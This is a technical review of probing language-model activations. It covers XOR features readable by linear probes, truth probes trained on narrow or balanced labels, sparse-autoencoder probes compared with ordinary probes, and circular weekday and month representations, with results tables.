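For a property with two equally common values, a score of −1,067 means an average penalty of 1,068 bits per word, whereas assigning equal probability to both values would give a penalty of one bit. The Gaussian probe was nevertheless often more accurate than Stańczak and colleagues' new probes. It was usually right, but extremely overconfident when it was wrong.

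Stańczak and colleagues attribute the collapse to coordinates that are not Gaussian, but estimation error is probably also part of the cause. A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries, and they kept grammatical values with as few as 20 examples. With so little data, the probe could have been badly overconfident even if the activations were Gaussian.

### Exclusive-ors that a linear probe can read

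In the counterexample to composition, no linear probe on two neurons could find their exclusive-or, but a linear probe on a whole layer of a language model can sometimes find the exclusive-or of two features. Samuel Marks reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* that he tried to disprove this and instead confirmed it.

Marks used statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations. He put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest, then trained logistic probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. The probes identified whether the speaker was Alice and whether the statement contained "not". They also predicted the exclusive-or of the two with near-perfect accuracy, although the model has no obvious use for it.

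In another test, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without negation. This equalises the two means, so a linear probe can no longer find "not". However, a linear probe could still read the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not". Combining the outputs of two linear probes, one for the speaker and one for the exclusive-or, can therefore recover "not" despite the linear erasure.

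If each of two yes/no features always adds the same vector, the four average activations are the corners of a parallelogram, and a linear probe cannot read the exclusive-or. If one corner lies even slightly outside the plane of the other three, a linear probe can separate the four averages into any two groups, including the exclusive-or grouping.

A commenter on the post suggested that this could happen by accident, because attention heads that help compute both features have to divide their attention between them, so the model represents one feature slightly differently when the other is present. Even a small difference can be enough. Suppose each feature moves the activations by 1 along its own axis, and both together move them a further 0.1 along a third axis. If the noise has standard deviation 0.01 in each direction, a linear probe can classify the exclusive-or with 99 per cent accuracy.

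### How solid the finding is

A linear boundary can get an exclusive-or right 75 per cent of the time, so a probe must beat that baseline before anyone can claim that it reads one. Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights to destroy what it had learned, and probes for the exclusive-or of speaker and negation no longer beat the baseline. High dimensionality alone therefore does not explain why they beat it in the trained model.

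Others had mixed results. One commenter probed an unnamed internal model for the speaker's name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for each feature exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but probes for their exclusive-or reached at most 75 per cent. The commenter expressed low confidence in this result. Another pair of researchers tested the very small model Pythia-70M and exceeded 75 per cent only at the last layer and at one point in training. A third commenter passed artificial features through random networks and found that the exclusive-or became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

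Marks's original dataset also had only 3,000 statements for 5,120 dimensions. Some probes on the shuffled network scored suspiciously far below 50 per cent, which Marks and a commenter traced to how he had split the data. If a word such as "India" appears mostly in true statements in the training set but is balanced overall, it must appear mostly in false ones in the test set, so a probe that relies on the word will tend to get those statements wrong. As a check, Marks reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs of a different kind.

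A more basic objection was to the post's premise that a model which linearly represents two features automatically represents their "and". The premise is true when the activations sit at the four corners of a square. But suppose two coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1, and each feature is present when its coordinate exceeds ½. The "and" is then the upper-right quarter of the square, and the best diagonal boundary classifies only 11 in 12 inputs correctly. Marks accepted the objection and said he had in mind tight clusters, such as Gaussians whose spread is small compared with the distance between them.

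If the main result holds, it weakens the simplest form of the model x = Af, where the columns of A represent only basic features that add up independently. One can still add each exclusive-or as a further feature, but then sparsity becomes hard to defend. The exclusive-or of two independent features that are each present half the time is also present half the time, and 20 basic features have more than a million exclusive-ors of two or more features. Nobody in the discussion showed that models represent the larger combinations, and several participants expected them to be represented more weakly or not at all.

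*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, a later study, deliberately uses an exclusive-or. It appends the word "True" or "False" to a model's own answer and labels the result by whether that word is right. The four combinations of correct or incorrect answer and appended word are equally common, so neither the answer's correctness nor the word predicts the label by itself. LDA trained on 643,000 to 1.22 million examples reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.71 on new questions for three small models. Since LDA relies on a difference in class means, the activations must contain some interaction between the answer and the word. Unlike the interaction between "Alice" and "not", this one is useful for the model to compute.

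A neural network with three hidden layers achieved an AUC 0.05 to 0.10 higher than LDA's. Poor covariance estimates cannot explain this gap, because there were so many examples and regularising the covariance matrix raised LDA's AUC by at most 0.010. The result is therefore strong evidence against the shared-covariance Gaussian model for these labels. Its implications for the language models are less clear, because the paper acknowledges that the network may have computed the exclusive-or itself.

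### Probes trained on narrow data

Readable exclusive-ors create a problem for probes trained on narrow data. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on statements without "not". In those statements, truth is the same as the exclusive-or of truth and the presence of "not", so the probe will use both directions if the model represents both. In statements with "not", the exclusive-or is the opposite of truth, so its direction pushes the probe toward the wrong answer.

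In this case the exclusive-or has a natural meaning, which is whether the city is in the country mentioned. If the city is in that country, a statement without "not" is true and a statement with "not" is false, and if it isn't, the reverse holds.

How much this lowers the probe's accuracy depends on the relative strength of the two signals. Suppose truth moves the activations by 1 in either direction along one axis, the exclusive-or moves them by some other amount along a perpendicular axis, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The best linear probe on the training data then has these accuracies.

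| Strength of the exclusive-or | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 91% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 50% |

A stronger exclusive-or makes the probe perform better in training and worse on the new statements. Marks found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but transfer from plain to negated statements was less reliable. The exclusive-or of speaker and negation also appeared only in directions with less variance than those of the basic features. The successful transfer to Bob's statements and the lower variance suggest that many exclusive-ors are too weak to harm a probe much.

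This failure resembles the one that Barin-Pacela and colleagues produced by withholding combinations of features, but it can occur even without superposition. Checking for correlations in the training data is not enough to rule it out, because a feature that never varies has no correlation with the label but can still determine what the probe learns. If the training data contain equally many statements with and without "not", and truth is independent of negation, the exclusive-or of the two no longer predicts the label, but a researcher can balance only the features she knows about.

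### Sparse features against ordinary probes

If activations are sums of a few sparse features, recovering those features first should make probing easier, particularly with little data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from detecting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another.

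Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose averages differed most between the classes. The competing methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the model's ordinary activations.

To avoid choosing methods by their test scores, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method with the best validation score for each task, as a researcher might. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

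Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes under harder conditions by reducing the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipping up to half of the labels. The SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings.

On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on their French translations. Although the feature appeared to represent a concept, it responded only to the English words.

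The choice of baseline also changed the apparent value of SAEs. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined SAE features from every token in a text, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes used only the last token. When the ordinary probes also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

SAEs did better at finding faults in the data. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output often differed from the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Three language models judged, by majority vote, that 25 per cent of a sample of those labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. In another dataset, SAE features revealed that AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human-written ones, so probes could easily use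 the punctuation to tell them apart. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that ordinary probes could also have uncovered both faults.

These results are evidence against using current SAEs for probing, but they leave the sparsity assumption largely untested. The simulations with known features showed that an SAE can learn the wrong directions even when the underlying features are perfectly sparse. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even probes on the true features might only slightly outperform ordinary linear probes. The small lead of sparse coding in the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues is consistent with that possibility.

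Newer comparisons include methods that do not assume sparse features. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, compares SAE features with a mixture of 9,000 Gaussians. The mixture method assigns each activation to one or more regions and selects the region most overrepresented among examples of the concept. An SAE describes the same activation as a sum of features. The two methods can therefore represent a concept differently, the mixture as a region and the SAE as a direction, even when both detect it.

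### Features that form circles

Some features need more than one direction to represent them. Lee and colleagues list several examples in trained networks. The days of the week and the months form circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and numbers form a spiral in three models that add two-digit numbers.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used an SAE to find the weekday and month circles. It grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked for shapes that could not be split into independent one-dimensional parts. It then moved a model's activations along the circle while the model answered questions such as "Two days from Monday is". The answers changed to match the new positions on the circle, so the model was using it.

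A linear probe can succeed or fail on the same representation, depending on the label. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle in order, a straight line can separate any single day, or the weekend, from the rest, but no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. A linear regression that predicts the days, numbered in order from 0 to 6, from their two coordinates reaches an R² of only 0.66, even though the coordinates determine the day exactly.

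The circle is also not Gaussian. If all the days are equally common, its two coordinates have zero covariance, yet their squares always add to 1. The circle is consistent with the equation x = Af, since two columns of A can represent the two coordinates, but it weakens the assumption that the entries of f are separate concepts that switch on independently.

Whether a relation has a linear representation can also depend on how often it appears in the training text. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose members often occur together, such as countries and their capitals. It found none for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives, so finding a linear representation for common pairs is weak evidence that rarer pairs have one.

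### Truth probes on new datasets

Researchers often test whether a probe has found a general concept by applying it to a dataset it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues give an early example, from word vectors, of performance that did not carry over to a second test. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" on one test, but fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one.

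*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* recently trained probes for truth on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and tested them on two others without further training. One of these, PopQA, has questions about obscure people and things. The table shows AUCs for a neural network and LDA, both trained with the balanced "True"/"False" labels, and for a neural network trained in the usual way on whether the answer was correct.

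| Model and test set | Balanced labels, neural network | Balanced labels, LDA | Usual labels, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.610 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.642 |
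| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.643 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

A probe trained on the usual labels can use anything that correlates with correct answers, such as their length. The balanced labels make any such cue useless by itself. On Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the usual labels scored higher on TriviaQA than those trained on the balanced labels, but lower on both new datasets, as one would expect if they had relied on cues specific to TriviaQA.

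The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the balanced probes read activations at the appended word and the other probes read them at the end of the answer. The balanced labels also do not remove every cue, since a probe that combines answer length with the appended word could still use a correlation between length and correctness.

On PopQA, the usual order of the probes was reversed for Qwen. The plain mean difference had the highest AUC, 0.672, although it had reached only 0.541 on the TriviaQA validation questions. PopQA's questions are ambiguous, and the models often asked for clarification, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer. The probe may therefore have detected requests for clarification instead of factual errors.

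The balanced probes also did not always transfer to a different position in the text. When the researchers removed the added word and applied the same probes at the end of the answer, Gemma's neural probe still had an AUC of 0.703. Llama's and Qwen's were not significantly better than chance.

A final experiment on Gemma tested how many dimensions the probe needs. The researchers kept only the directions along which the TriviaQA activations varied most and retrained the neural network probe on them. With 32 of the 2,304 dimensions, the probe kept 82 per cent of its above-chance AUC on TriviaQA but only 26 per cent on PopQA. With 256, it lost nothing on PopQA. Directions that matter little on the training questions can carry much of the signal on new ones, so testing only on TriviaQA would not show how much is lost by discarding them.
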